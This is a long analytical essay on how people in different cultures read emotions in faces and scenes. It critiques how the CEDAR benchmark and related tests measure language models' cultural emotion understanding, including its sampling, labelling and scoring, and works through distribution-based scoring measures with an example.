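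They therefore gave 88 students in Taiwan one of four versions of the story, in which the killer was either a student or a postal worker and either Taiwanese or American. The students rated 28 possible causes from 1 to 7. Personal causes averaged about 4.1 and situational ones about 3.8, the opposite of what the researchers expected if Chinese people favour situational explanations. Personal causes averaged 4.56 for the student killer and 3.61 for the postal worker, but the killer's nationality made no significant difference to those ratings.

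This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese people don't make the error, but it doesn't show whether they make it less than Americans do, because the experiment had no American group. Lien and colleagues accept the result about the fish. They suggest that sensitivity to circumstances can also lead people to explain an act by the person's character, because someone who is very aware of the rule against harming a teacher may conclude that only an unusual person would break it. A test designer who assumed that East Asian readers prefer situational explanations would have marked many of these students' answers as untypical of their culture.

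### A face among other faces

Masuda, Ellsworth and colleagues (2008), in *Placing the Face in Context*, asked whether the people around someone affect how viewers read that person's face. They drew cartoons of a boy with four other children behind him, and varied his expression and theirs independently. In the first study, 39 American and 36 Japanese students rated from 0 to 9 how angry, sad and happy the central boy was. The table shows the average happiness ratings when he was smiling.

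| Expression of the other children | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.38 | 7.06 |
| Neutral | 6.95 | 6.31 |
| Sad | 7.09 | 5.86 |
| Angry | 7.30 | 5.88 |

The Japanese students rated the boy more than a point less happy when the other children looked sad or angry, while the Americans' ratings changed little. By partial eta squared, this difference between the groups accounted for 9.7% of the variation in happiness ratings. The figure was 4.8% when the boy looked sad and 3.5% when he looked angry.

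In a second study, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 27 Japanese students and 22 English-speaking Westerners in Japan. Both groups looked mainly at the central boy for the first second, then the Japanese students began to look more at the others. So the groups differed in what they looked at as well as in how they reported it. The effect on ratings appeared again for happiness and sadness but was not statistically significant for anger.

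A test that scores majority labels could easily miss these differences. Nearly everyone would presumably call the smiling boy happy, whoever is standing behind him, and Masuda and colleagues did not expect the most common answer to differ between the groups. The groups differ in how happy he seems to them and in whether he also seems a little sad. Their ratings also overlap. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, then about a quarter of the time a randomly chosen Japanese student would still rate the boy among angry faces as happier than a randomly chosen American would.

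Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Do surrounding figures' emotions affect judgment of the target figure's emotion?*, repeated the test with photographs, made all five people the same size and had every participant look for ten seconds. The 44 students in Japan rated the central person's emotion 0.47 points lower on average when the surrounding faces did not match it. The average rating fell by 0.19 points among 44 Asian Canadians and changed by 0.01 among 44 European Canadians. Cultural group explained 7.7% of the variation in these scores. A label such as "East Asian" would group the Asian Canadians with the Japanese students, although on this measure they were at least as close to the European Canadians.

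Other laboratories have partly replicated earlier findings about East Asian viewers' gaze. *Differences in Sequential Eye Movement Behavior between Taiwanese and American Viewers* confirmed that East Asian viewers spread their gaze more widely, but found only a trend towards spending more of their time on the surrounding faces. In *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants*, the Chinese participants looked around the edges of faces more than at the features, a different pattern from the one reported in earlier studies of East Asians.

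Westerners sometimes use context too. Masuda and colleagues (2012) describe a Canadian experiment in which participants heard about a situation and then saw a face that did not fit it. For instance, a frightened face followed a story about a stolen hubcap. About 70% judged the emotion by the situation rather than the face. *Culture and emotion perception* also notes that North Americans can be as sensitive to context as East Asians under some conditions, though they are generally less so. The cultural difference seems to depend on the kind of context, which a test using only rows of faces would not reveal.

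### What people recognize everywhere

Researchers have also long studied how similarly people read emotions. In the early 1970s, Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard each collected photographs of faces that Americans agreed showed a particular emotion, and asked people in other countries to choose the word that fitted each face. People in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa mostly chose the same words. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen found similar results in New Guinea, where they asked people with very little exposure to Westerners to match faces to stories.

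Critics attacked these methods, but Masuda and colleagues conclude in their 2008 review of this work that later, better-controlled studies have consistently supported the idea that people from different cultures read certain expressions in broadly the same way. In their own pilot study, American and Japanese students who saw the cartoon boy without the other children also agreed about his emotion, and differed slightly on its strength in only one case.

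People from different cultures may agree about the emotion in a face partly because studies give them a short list of words to choose from. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, the emotions that people see in faces vary substantially between cultures when the method doesn't constrain their answers. Cultures can differ even with fixed categories. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* describes an experiment in which East Asian observers had trouble categorizing fearful and disgusted faces, but Western observers didn't. The East Asian observers looked mostly at the eyes, which carry little information about disgust.

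In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, along with what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sports match. The links between expressions and contexts were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence that people make similar faces on similar occasions, but weaker evidence about how they interpret those faces. A single system classified the expressions from every region, so the study could not show whether viewers in those regions would read them alike.

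Two people can also recognize an emotion correctly but value it differently. Jeanne Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung, in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), asked people how they usually feel and how they would ideally like to feel. European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and similar feelings more than Chinese people in Hong Kong did. The Hong Kong Chinese and the Asian Americans valued calm more than European Americans did. Culture influenced the feelings people wanted more than the feelings they reported having.

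This might affect how people respond to the white lanterns, since a viewer who values calm may enjoy a quiet scene that another viewer finds dull. But the study measured only how much people value calm, not whether they see it in a picture. Before using such findings in a test of interpretation, a designer would have to show separately that the preference changes how people read the scene.

### Culture that people cannot put into words

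In *Improving Cultural Analysis* (2017), the sociologist Omar Lizardo gives a reason to doubt that people can always say what framework they use when asked. He separates public culture, which exists in things like texts and institutions, from personal culture, which individuals carry with them and which takes two forms. Declarative culture is what a person can put into words, such as a belief or a reason for doing something, and people can learn it from being told once or twice. Nondeclarative culture consists of skills, habits and associations that people acquire slowly through repeated experience and use without having to recall them.

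Lizardo uses "declarative" more broadly than the definition used for benchmarks. "Family comes first" is declarative in his sense because a person can say it, even though no answer key could mark it right or wrong. He also argues that people can have declarative culture without the nondeclarative kind, and vice versa. Someone may sincerely state a value that has little effect on how they react, or react in a way they have never had to explain.

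Reading experiments offer some support for this. Reynolds and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which music students and physical education students read two ambiguous passages. One could describe a prison break or a wrestling match, and the other an evening of cards or of chamber music. Most readers settled on the interpretation that matched their own subject, and most said they had not noticed any alternative while reading. In later versions of the experiment, more readers noticed an alternative. The original music students were all women and the physical education students all men, so sex may explain some of the difference between the groups.

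The results of the experiments on faces are less clear. In the first cartoon study, 72% of the Japanese students said the background had influenced them and 72% of the Americans said it had not, which matches their ratings quite well. But with photographs, 59% of the European Canadians thought the surrounding faces had influenced them, although the average effect on their ratings was close to zero. They may have been wrong about themselves, or the faces may have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

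The results of a test of interpretation therefore depend on what the designer asks people to do. Asking "What do people in your country think of white lanterns?" invites an answer from declarative culture, and perhaps a stereotype, while asking "What do you feel when you look at this?" comes closer to getting a reading. Thick evaluation has a related difficulty because it relies on people's own explanations, which they may construct afterwards.

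### Differences within a country

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scales for values such as individualism. About 80% of the variation in these values was between people in the same country. They suggest that it may often make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, or of rich and poor, than of countries.

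The remaining 20% is compatible with clear differences between countries. Suppose that two countries of equal size have the same spread of scores on some value, and that their averages differ by one standard deviation of that spread, which psychologists would call a large gap. Country would then account for exactly 20% of the total variation. But if one person were chosen at random from each country, the one from the lower-scoring country would still score higher about 24% of the time, so nationality is a poor guide to any one person's values. The 20% figure also comes from surveys of values, and people's readings of scenes and remarks could vary more or less than this.

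People can read the same event differently even within one university. A month after Taiwan's 2000 presidential election, Lien and colleagues asked students to rate 25 possible reasons for James Soong's defeat on a scale from 0 to 100. The 20 students who had not supported him gave his personal shortcomings an average of 69.1, compared with 57.5 among his 24 supporters. Supporters rated circumstances higher than non-supporters did, at 50.1 compared with 39.7. The two groups gave similar explanations for the defeat of another candidate, whom neither favoured. A benchmark designer who collected "the Taiwanese reading" of Soong's defeat would therefore get an answer that depended on which party's voters responded.

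### What a test would need

First, a designer has to show with human data that the groups read each item differently, because intuition is a poor guide. Reynolds and colleagues describe an analysis of a reading test taken by 30,000 Black and white American children. The analysis looked for questions that one group found harder than its overall scores would predict. Only three questions met a strict standard, two that disadvantaged Black children and one that favoured them. Other researchers who read through the test looking for bias picked out five different questions as probably biased and missed the two with the strongest bias against Black children.

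One of those two asked what "character" meant in a passage about friendly islanders. Most white pupils chose "nature", the keyed answer, and many Black pupils chose "style", which is arguably just as good in everyday speech. Publishers try to avoid such questions, so three may be fewer than ordinary writing would yield. Still, a designer who collects everyday material should expect many items to show no difference between the groups.

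The Americans in the cartoon study gave higher happiness ratings overall, but this might only mean that they use rating scales differently. The more useful result was that changing the background shifted only one group's ratings. A benchmark could similarly rule out simple differences in scale use by presenting each scene in two versions and checking whether the shift between them differs across groups.

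With few respondents, two groups can appear to read a scene differently when they don't. Suppose that in each group 60% of people read a scene as mourning and 40% as calm. If a designer asks five people from each group, the number behind each question in BLEnD and CulturalBench, the two majority labels will disagree 43% of the time by chance. With 101 people from each group, this falls to about 4%. A designer who writes a thousand scenes and keeps those on which two panels of five disagree could end up with a test in which most of the differences are due to chance, unless new panels confirm them.

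Measuring the spread within each group takes even larger samples. If 70% of one group and 50% of another see mourning, a designer needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The designer would also need to record traits such as age, occupation and politics to see whether one of them explains the readings better than nationality does. With 90 people in each of ten groups, a 1,000-item test would need 900,000 answers, so most designers would have to use far fewer items or groups.

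## Building a test from scenes that arouse different emotions

Dai and colleagues built the CEDAR benchmark from scenes like the white lanterns. Each item has a description of a situation, a question about how someone in it feels, and the same 14 emotions as answer choices. Every item appears in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, and each language has its own correct answer. For the lantern picture, the answer is sadness in Chinese and Japanese and contentment in the other five languages.

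Native speakers supplied the correct answers, but language models wrote the scenes and chose which ones the native speakers saw. This affects how the scores can be interpreted.

### From a cultural fact to a story

Much of the raw material came from collections of cultural knowledge. About 16,000 sentences came from CultureBank, which gathers what people write online about life in different cultures, and 14,000 from JETHICS, a Japanese set of moral scenarios. Another 6,304 came from the Cultural Atlas, a guide to the backgrounds of migrant groups, and 3,482 from ArabCulture, a test of everyday knowledge in the Arab world. CulturalBench contributed 1,227 questions. From the two largest sources, Dai and colleagues kept only entries on which people had largely agreed.

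GPT-4.5 turned each sentence into a story up to 200 characters long that named no country or nationality, and added a question about how the main character feels before, during or after some action. This produced about 42,000 stories. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote them in the second person and removed phrases that gave the emotion away. People checked a sample of 100 and found that the model had succeeded in 93. Other programs then removed stories that were too short or too long, involved no social interaction or contained toxic content.

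In one finished story, a host at dinner shows you how to eat with your right hand and encourages you to try. The question is how you feel as you eat with your hands for the first time. The correct answer is amusement in Hindi and embarrassment in the other six languages. Many Hindi speakers have eaten this way since childhood, but the story makes them a foreign guest, so their answer hardly shows how they would interpret the scene from within their own culture.

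### Letting models choose the scenes

Asking five people in each of seven languages about 42,000 stories would have required nearly 1.5 million answers. Dai and colleagues therefore used three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5, to make the first selection. Each model answered every question as if it were a native speaker of each language. If at least two models agreed, their answer became the provisional label for that language. They then dropped stories on which all three models disagreed and stories with the same provisional label in every language, which left about 7,000.

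This filter removes any scene that divides people but not models. For example, *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel if their parents arranged a marriage for them without their input. The most common answer was anger in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and "neutral" in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. GPT-4 answered "anger" for all six countries. If CEDAR's three models had also answered "anger" for every country, the filter would have removed the scene. CEDAR therefore probably leaves out many of the cases in which models miss a cultural difference entirely, and those cases would best support the critics of knowledge benchmarks.

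The filter may also keep scenes where models' answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. If people in all seven languages read a scene the same way, a model whose answer changes with the language must be wrong at least once. Claude and Gemini were also among the 17 models that Dai and colleagues later tested, so the selection may have affected their scores, though the direction is unclear.

### Valence and arousal

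To choose among the 7,000, Dai and colleagues used a model of emotion that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. It places emotions on a scale of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and a scale of arousal, from calm to activated. The two scales divide emotions into four quadrants. Dai and colleagues assigned their 14 emotions to these quadrants as follows.

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
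|---|---|---|
| High arousal | amusement, happiness, surprise | anger, disgust, fear, pain |
| Low arousal | awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy | embarrassment, sadness |

They used a program to group stories with similar meanings. Within each group, they scored each story by how much the quadrants of the models' provisional labels varied across languages, and kept the highest-scoring one. This left 1,166 stories.

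The quadrants are a rough guide to how different two readings are. Happiness and contentment count as different because they fall in different quadrants, although many people would use either word for a pleasant evening with friends. Contentment and sympathy count as alike because they share a quadrant. Some placements are also debatable, such as treating desire and awe as calm emotions, or surprise as always pleasant.

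Models may be especially unreliable on arousal. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared models' ratings of pictures with people's. In all three sets of pictures, the correlation was above 0.84 for valence but between 0.44 and 0.52 for arousal. If models have the same difficulty with stories, some of the differences used to select stories for CEDAR will be the models' mistakes about arousal.

For the picture items, students also searched Google and Baidu for a picture to match each story, and Gemini generated one when they found none. GPT-4.5 then cut from the story anything that the picture showed. The model also answered each question with and without the picture, and Dai and colleagues discarded items on which its answer stayed the same. They chose 400 of the about 600 remaining items by the same quadrant method. The full test therefore has 1,166 + 400 = 1,566 items in each of seven languages,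 or 10,962 in all.

Some picture items ask how another person feels, such as the person standing near the lanterns, while the text items ask how "you" feel. Judging someone else's feelings and reporting one's own may depend on culture in different ways, so it would be a mistake to treat the two sets as the same test with and without pictures.

### Translation and human labels

GPT-4.5 translated the items from English into the other six languages, and native speakers checked them. Items first written in Japanese or Arabic had already been translated into English, so they were translated back into their original language. Native speakers rated a random sample of 100 translations, on average, 9.16 out of 10 for keeping the facts and 9.36 for fluency. Those are good scores, but neither measures whether a translation keeps the emotional tone of the original.

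The translated list of emotions is a bigger concern. Belay and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which about half of machine translations from English into Chinese failed to preserve the emotion, partly because of emotion words. CEDAR's stories contain few such words, but all its answer options are emotion words. In the Chinese prompt, the word for "amusement" is closer to "delight", so readers who would choose "happiness" in English may choose it instead. The Japanese word for "embarrassment" also covers shame and shyness. If the annotators saw the same lists as the models, some differences between languages will reflect what the options mean rather than how people read the scenes.

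At least five native speakers, recruited through the online platform Prolific, labelled each item in each language. If no emotion received a majority, two more people voted. An early version of the paper states that the annotators came from the target region, but the published version describes them only as native speakers. This could matter because people living abroad may interpret events differently from people in their home country, as Lien and colleagues suggested about Chinese students in the United States. A single Spanish label for each item also cannot show whether people in Mexico and Spain interpret it differently.

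### Three ways to score a model

For accuracy, an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority label in that language.

Emotion prediction propensity shows whether a model uses an emotion too often. For emotion *e*, it is

*ρ_e* = *N*(model answers *e*) / *N*(correct answer is *e*),

where *N* is the number of items. A value of 1 means that the model gives the emotion as often as it is correct. On picture items, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.00 for amusement, which was the correct answer 124 times across the seven languages, so the model must have given it about 372 times.

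Quadrant bias does the same for Russell's quadrants, but as a difference rather than a ratio. For quadrant *q*, it is

*β_q* = [*N*(model's answer is in *q*) − *N*(correct answer is in *q*)] / *N*(all items) × 100%.

If the model answers every item, its four biases add up to zero. Gemini's bias on picture items was +17.5% for pleasant, high-arousal emotions and −19.1% for pleasant, low-arousal ones. Neither of these two measures shows whether the model was right about any particular scene, because a model could give each emotion exactly as often as people did and still be wrong on every item.

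Dai and colleagues conclude that models generally favour high-arousal emotions. Much of Gemini's bias comes from answering "amusement" or "happiness" where people chose "contentment" or "awe". All four emotions are pleasant, and the first two count as higher-arousal only because Dai and colleagues classified them that way.

### How the models did

The table shows average accuracy for some of the 17 models, along with two simple ways of answering that ignore the scene.

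| Model or method | Text (%) | Pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.31 | 41.10 |
| GPT-4o | 46.57 | 35.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.21 | 40.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.49 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.31 | 39.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.09 | 39.66 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 27.76 | 26.52 |
| Always answering "contentment" | 18.5 | 28.0 |
| Guessing at random | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Gemini had the highest average on both parts. Its seven text scores average 48.45%, not the printed 47.31%, but it comes first either way. Accuracy also varied a lot between languages. On text, Claude scored 61.79% in English and 29.60% in Japanese. Of the 15 models tested on both parts, 12 had lower averages with pictures than with text, although Dai and colleagues write that models consistently did worse with pictures. The exceptions were Mistral Small 3.2, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-Omni-Flash.

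All 17 models came out in 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Dai and colleagues set a maximum length of 128 tokens. If this limit covered the reasoning that some models write before they answer, it may have cut those models off.

The few newer results come from *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model from 2026. The model scored 37.12% on text and 31.50% on pictures, below the best of the earlier models. The paper also introduces a method in which the model estimates a changing mixture of national value profiles from the wording of a conversation and uses it to plan a reply. This raised the scores to 41.82% on text and 37.41% on pictures.

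The method's success is weaker evidence about culture than it looks. On text, the method raised the score of another model, Gemma 3 12B, from 31.40% to 41.90%. But SocialAgent, which simulates several social perspectives without modelling culture, raised the same model's score to 39.91%, achieving about four-fifths of the same improvement. Models may do badly on CEDAR partly because they answer too quickly.

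### What a constant answer scores

Contentment is the correct answer to 783 of the 2,800 picture items, counting each language separately, and to 1,508 of the 8,162 text items. A program that always answered "contentment" would score 28.0% on pictures and 18.5% on text. Picture scores in the thirties are much less impressive compared with this 28.0% baseline than with the 7.1% expected from random guessing.

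In some languages, even well-known models failed to beat the constant answer. GPT-4o scored 26.01% on the Chinese picture items, where answering "contentment" every time would have scored 26.75%. The difference is about three items, so the result is more fairly called a draw. Of the 97 picture scores that Dai and colleagues report across all models and languages, 16 fall below the constant answer, none of them in English.

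GPT-4o's score of 26.01% is also odd, because every score on a 400-item test should be a multiple of 0.25%. Dai and colleagues presumably excluded some replies, perhaps those that named no emotion on the list.

On text, the most common label is contentment in Arabic, English and Spanish, embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese, relief in Hindi and happiness in Swahili. A program that always gave the most common label for each language would score 21.6%. In Japanese it would score 28.0%, not far below Claude's 29.60%.

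The options do not include "neutral", so someone who would feel nothing in particular on hearing where their surname comes from still has to choose an emotion. Contentment may often be the nearest fit, which could be one reason it is so common.

### English instructions for Japanese scenes

In the main test, the instructions and list of emotions were in the same language as the scene. Dai and colleagues also tried other language combinations with two models. The table gives Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the picture items.

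| Language of the scene | Instructions in the same language (%) | Instructions in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 38.56 | 50.00 |
| Chinese | 30.00 | 47.62 |
| English | 48.37 | 48.37 |
| Hindi | 44.38 | 46.27 |
| Japanese | 30.46 | 44.14 |
| Spanish | 46.65 | 52.82 |
| Swahili | 40.00 | 47.83 |

Gemma's accuracy on Japanese scenes was 30.46% with Japanese instructions and 44.14% with English ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that using one language throughout may strengthen stereotypes that the model associates with that language. But Japanese instructions led to lower scores than English ones on scenes in all seven languages, including English, where accuracy fell from 48.37% to 32.39%. Gemma may have trouble with the Japanese instructions or emotion words, which would lower its scores regardless of what it knew about Japan.

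This also weakens Dai and colleagues' claim that models have not learned how non-Western people feel, which they base on the lower scores in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili. With English instructions, the gap between Gemma's scores on English and Chinese picture items shrank from 18 points to less than one, and the model did better on Arabic scenes than on English ones. The gaps on text shrank less, with Gemma still scoring 53.91% in English and 43.03% in Japanese.

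The ranking of models also depends on the instructions. With English instructions throughout, Gemma averaged about 48% on pictures, seven points more than Gemini's top score in the main test. These results don't show how Gemini would have done under the same conditions. Other studies have examined prompt language more fully, but on this test alone it can matter more than the choice among the leading models.

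### How often people really differ

Dai and colleagues describe CEDAR as consisting entirely of scenes that arouse different emotions in different cultures. But they chose the 1,166 stories and 400 picture items before any native speaker labelled them, and the finished test contains the same number of each. They seem not to have removed any items for receiving the same human label in all seven languages. They also don't report how often the labels differ.

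It does report how many items have each label in each language, which is enough to calculate the minimum number of items whose labels differ. For text items, the correct answer is embarrassment for 326 in Japanese but only 166 in English, and contentment for 163 in Japanese but 264 in English. Adding up such differences across all 14 emotions shows that at least 242 of the 1,166 text items (21%) have different labels in the two languages. For picture items, the minimum is 8%. The true figures could be much higher, since two languages can have the same totals and still disagree on many individual items.

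In 6 of the 15 published examples, six languages share a label and only one differs. A model that gave the majority reading in every language would be right six times out of seven on these items. One of them describes the reader enjoying a spicy dish with pork, and the label is contentment in every language except Arabic, where it is disgust. Knowing about Islamic dietary rules would probably be enough to get the Arabic label right, so the item comes close to testing declarative knowledge.

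Even a full count of differing labels would overstate the cultural differences, because panels of five often disagree by chance, and some disagreement is more likely with seven panels. If 70% of people in every group read a scene as happy and 30% as calm, the seven majority labels would not all match on about 71% of such scenes.

Over more than a thousand stories, Japanese speakers chose embarrassment almost twice as often as English speakers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The meaning of the Japanese word might explain part of it, as might the habits of a few annotators who each labelled many items. But if the difference is real, it is probably the best evidence in CEDAR that models miss cultural shifts. Embarrassment and sadness together make up 34% of the Japanese labels and 20% of the English ones. Models chose these two labels about as often as people did on English text,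 but around 20 points less often on Japanese text.

Small differences would not be surprising. *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation*, which combined data on more than 31,000 people from 124 data sets, confirmed Tsai, Knutson and Fung's finding that culture affects how people want to feel more than how they report feeling. CEDAR's questions are about how people would feel. Questions about how they would like to feel might separate the groups better.

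### How well one reader matches the key

CEDAR's paper reports no human score to compare with the models' 41% and 47%. Most human readers could not score 100%, because any annotator who was outvoted on an item would have got it wrong.

The closest thing to a human score comes from a quality check in which two new native speakers of each language labelled 100 text items and 70 picture items. Dai and colleagues compared their answers with the final labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 on text and from 0.69 to 0.77 on pictures. If the calculation treats all mismatches between emotions alike, these values imply that any two sets of labels matched on about 89% of text items on average, and on 73% to 80% of picture items.

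Another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with such close agreement. Dai and colleagues report that 6,477 of the 8,162 text items have "valid minority labels", meaning that some annotators chose an emotion other than the final label, so everyone agreed on at most 21% of items. If each of five annotators independently had an 89% chance of giving the final label, they would all agree on about 56%. An agreement rate of 21% would require an average chance no higher than about 73%. Dai and colleagues nevertheless say they targeted scenes with high consensus.

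By either figure, a typical native speaker would score well above the best model on text, so the models' low scores probably reflect a real weakness and not just an unreasonable answer key. But CEDAR does not show that the weakness is cultural. A model could lose most of its marks by misjudging everyday situations in ways that readers in all seven languages would notice.

Dai and colleagues also rescored four models on text, accepting either of the two emotions annotators chose most often for each item, which is one of several ways to handle disagreement among annotators. They used macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. They conclude that models still do better in Western languages, but the two strongest models don't fit that pattern well. GPT-4o scored higher in Hindi (0.677) than in Spanish (0.646), and Claude did better in Arabic, Chinese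 and Japanese than in Spanish.

### Tests that start from other evidence

CULEMO reports how often the majority answers in two countries match, a comparison that CEDAR leaves out. It has 400 short questions about how people would feel in a given situation, such as failing to tip a waiter, with six possible answers: joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. At least five people in each country answered every question. Belay and colleagues found that the majority answers matched on 29% of questions for Germany and India, the lowest share for any pair, and on 55%, the highest, for the United Arab Emirates paired with either Ethiopia or Germany.

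These differences are large, especially since people chose from only six answers. But some of them will have arisen by chance because the panels were small. On a question about how people would feel on being accepted as a medical student, the majority label was joy in five countries and neutral in Germany, which probably understates how happy German applicants are.

The leading scores on CULEMO were higher than on CEDAR, though CULEMO's shorter list of answers makes the scores hard to compare. GPT-4 reached 65% on Mexico with Spanish prompts. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, reached 72% on Germany with German prompts but 6% on the United Arab Emirates with Arabic ones. Neutral answers were common in Germany, so a model that often answers "neutral" may score well there without understanding anything about Germans.

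ArtELingo, from 2022, records emotional reactions to works of art. It contains 80,000 items with captions in English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and a later version covers 28 languages. Dai and colleagues object that art is a narrow subject. But ArtELingo isn't limited to works that divide cultures, so its data could be used to estimate how often cultures differ over a work of art. CEDAR can't be used to estimate this for everyday scenes, because models removed the scenes that seemed to have the same meaning everywhere.

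*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta et al., 2026) starts from a psychological study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The emotions included socially engaging ones, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which bring people closer together, and disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert a person's independence. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while European Americans said the reverse.

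Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the same survey to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told each to answer as a member of one of the groups. They sampled every answer 190 times to compare the distribution of the models' ratings with that of people's ratings. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It registers a change in intensity even when the most common rating stays the same, as in the experiments with the smiling cartoon boy.

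All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for both groups. This matched the pattern for Latin Americans but reversed the one for European Americans, who are well represented in the text that models learn from. The result counts against the idea that models misread people mainly because they were trained on too little writing from those people's culture. It does not show that models misread scenes, because the survey covers what people would express, and people may hide what they feel.

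The models' answers also varied much less than people's, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had little effect. CEDAR's accuracy score would not have shown this, because a model that answered "contentment" all 190 times would get full marks for a scene on which three of five annotators chose contentment and two chose embarrassment.

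## Scoring a model when human readers disagree

A model scored against CEDAR's majority labels gets no credit for an answer that two of five annotators chose, the same as for an answer that nobody chose. Majority labels also distort how far apart two groups are. If a scene has only two possible readings, and 95% of one group and 55% of another see mourning, both groups get the same label. Groups at 52% and 48% get different labels, even though they are only 4 percentage points apart and the first two are 40 points apart.

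Researchers long treated disagreement among annotators mostly as error. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces this approach to Dawid and Skene, whose 1979 method estimates each item's true label and each annotator's reliability together. More recent work keeps the full distribution of labels, on the view that disagreement carries information.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two versions of this task. In one, a system predicts the share of annotators who gave each label. In the other, it predicts which label each annotator gave. The second may suit groups whose members differ a lot, but it requires information about each annotator.

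### Distances between distributions

The simplest way to compare two distributions is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the shares. If 70% of people see mourning and 30% see calm, and a model predicts 50% for each, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Half of this figure is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

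Manhattan distance ignores how far apart the answers are. If everyone rates a face 7 out of 9 for happiness, it treats predictions of 6 and 0 as equally wrong. Wasserstein distance, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, measures how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the readers' answers, so it counts a prediction of 0 as seven times worse than a prediction of 6. For this reason, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) uses it for rating scales. To use it for a list of emotions, a designer would first have to decide how far apart any two emotions are.

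*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports four measures: Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to an answer that many people chose. Systems trained on a single label per item did poorly at predicting the distribution of people's answers.

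A small distance does not always mean that a model understands a group. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers with World Values Survey responses from three countries. Responses in Slovakia and the United States were more spread out than in the third country, and the models reproduced them less closely. The paper therefore attributes the pattern of distances to the shape of the human distributions and not to cultural competence. If 95% of people in a country agree on something, a model that always gives the popular answer will have a Manhattan distance of only 0.1 from their responses.

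It is also debatable whether a model's own answers should vary as much as a group's do. If 70% of a group see mourning, 20% calm and 10% joy, a model that always answers "mourning" will agree with a randomly chosen member 70% of the time. A model that varies its answers in the human proportions will agree only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. *Instance-Level Costs* points out that distribution scores measure how well a model matches human answers, not how good its decisions are. These scores make most sense when a model has to estimate the share of people who give each answer, or when researchers use many of its answers to stand in for a population.

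### A worked example

None of these distances directly measures whether a model's answers differ between groups as people's do. In the following example, which uses invented figures, two groups read the same scene, and two models predict how each group will read it.

| | Mourning | Calm | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model 1, for either group | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
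| Model 2, for group A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model 2, for group B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The human shift *h* is group B's shares minus group A's, or (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The model's shift *m* is the same subtraction using its predictions. To score the model, multiply the two shifts answer by answer, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squares of the human shift:

*s* = (*m* · *h*) / (*h* · *h*).

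This score projects the model's shift onto the human shift. A score of 1 means the model moves as far as people do along the direction in which people differ. If the score is between 0 and 1, the model moves less than people do, and if it is above 1, the model moves farther. A negative score means the model moves in the opposite direction.

The sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.56. Model 1 makes the same prediction for both groups, so its shift and score are both zero. Model 2's shift is (−0.85, 0.85, 0). Multiplying it by the human shift gives 0.51 + 0.34 + 0 = 0.85, so its score is 0.85/0.56, or about 1.5.

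| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels correct | 1 of 2 at most | 2 of 2 |
| Average Manhattan distance | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average cross-entropy | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Shift score | 0 | 1.5 |

Model 2 gets both majority labels right and has the smaller average distance, but it overstates the majority reading in both groups. In group A, it gives calm and joy a combined 10%, when 30% of people choose one of those readings. In group B, it gives joy 5%, when the true figure is 30%. An application built on Model 2 would treat nearly everyone in A as mourning and nearly everyone in B as calm. Cross-entropy ranks Model 1 slightly ahead because it penalizes these confident mistakes, so even the order of the two models depends on the measure.

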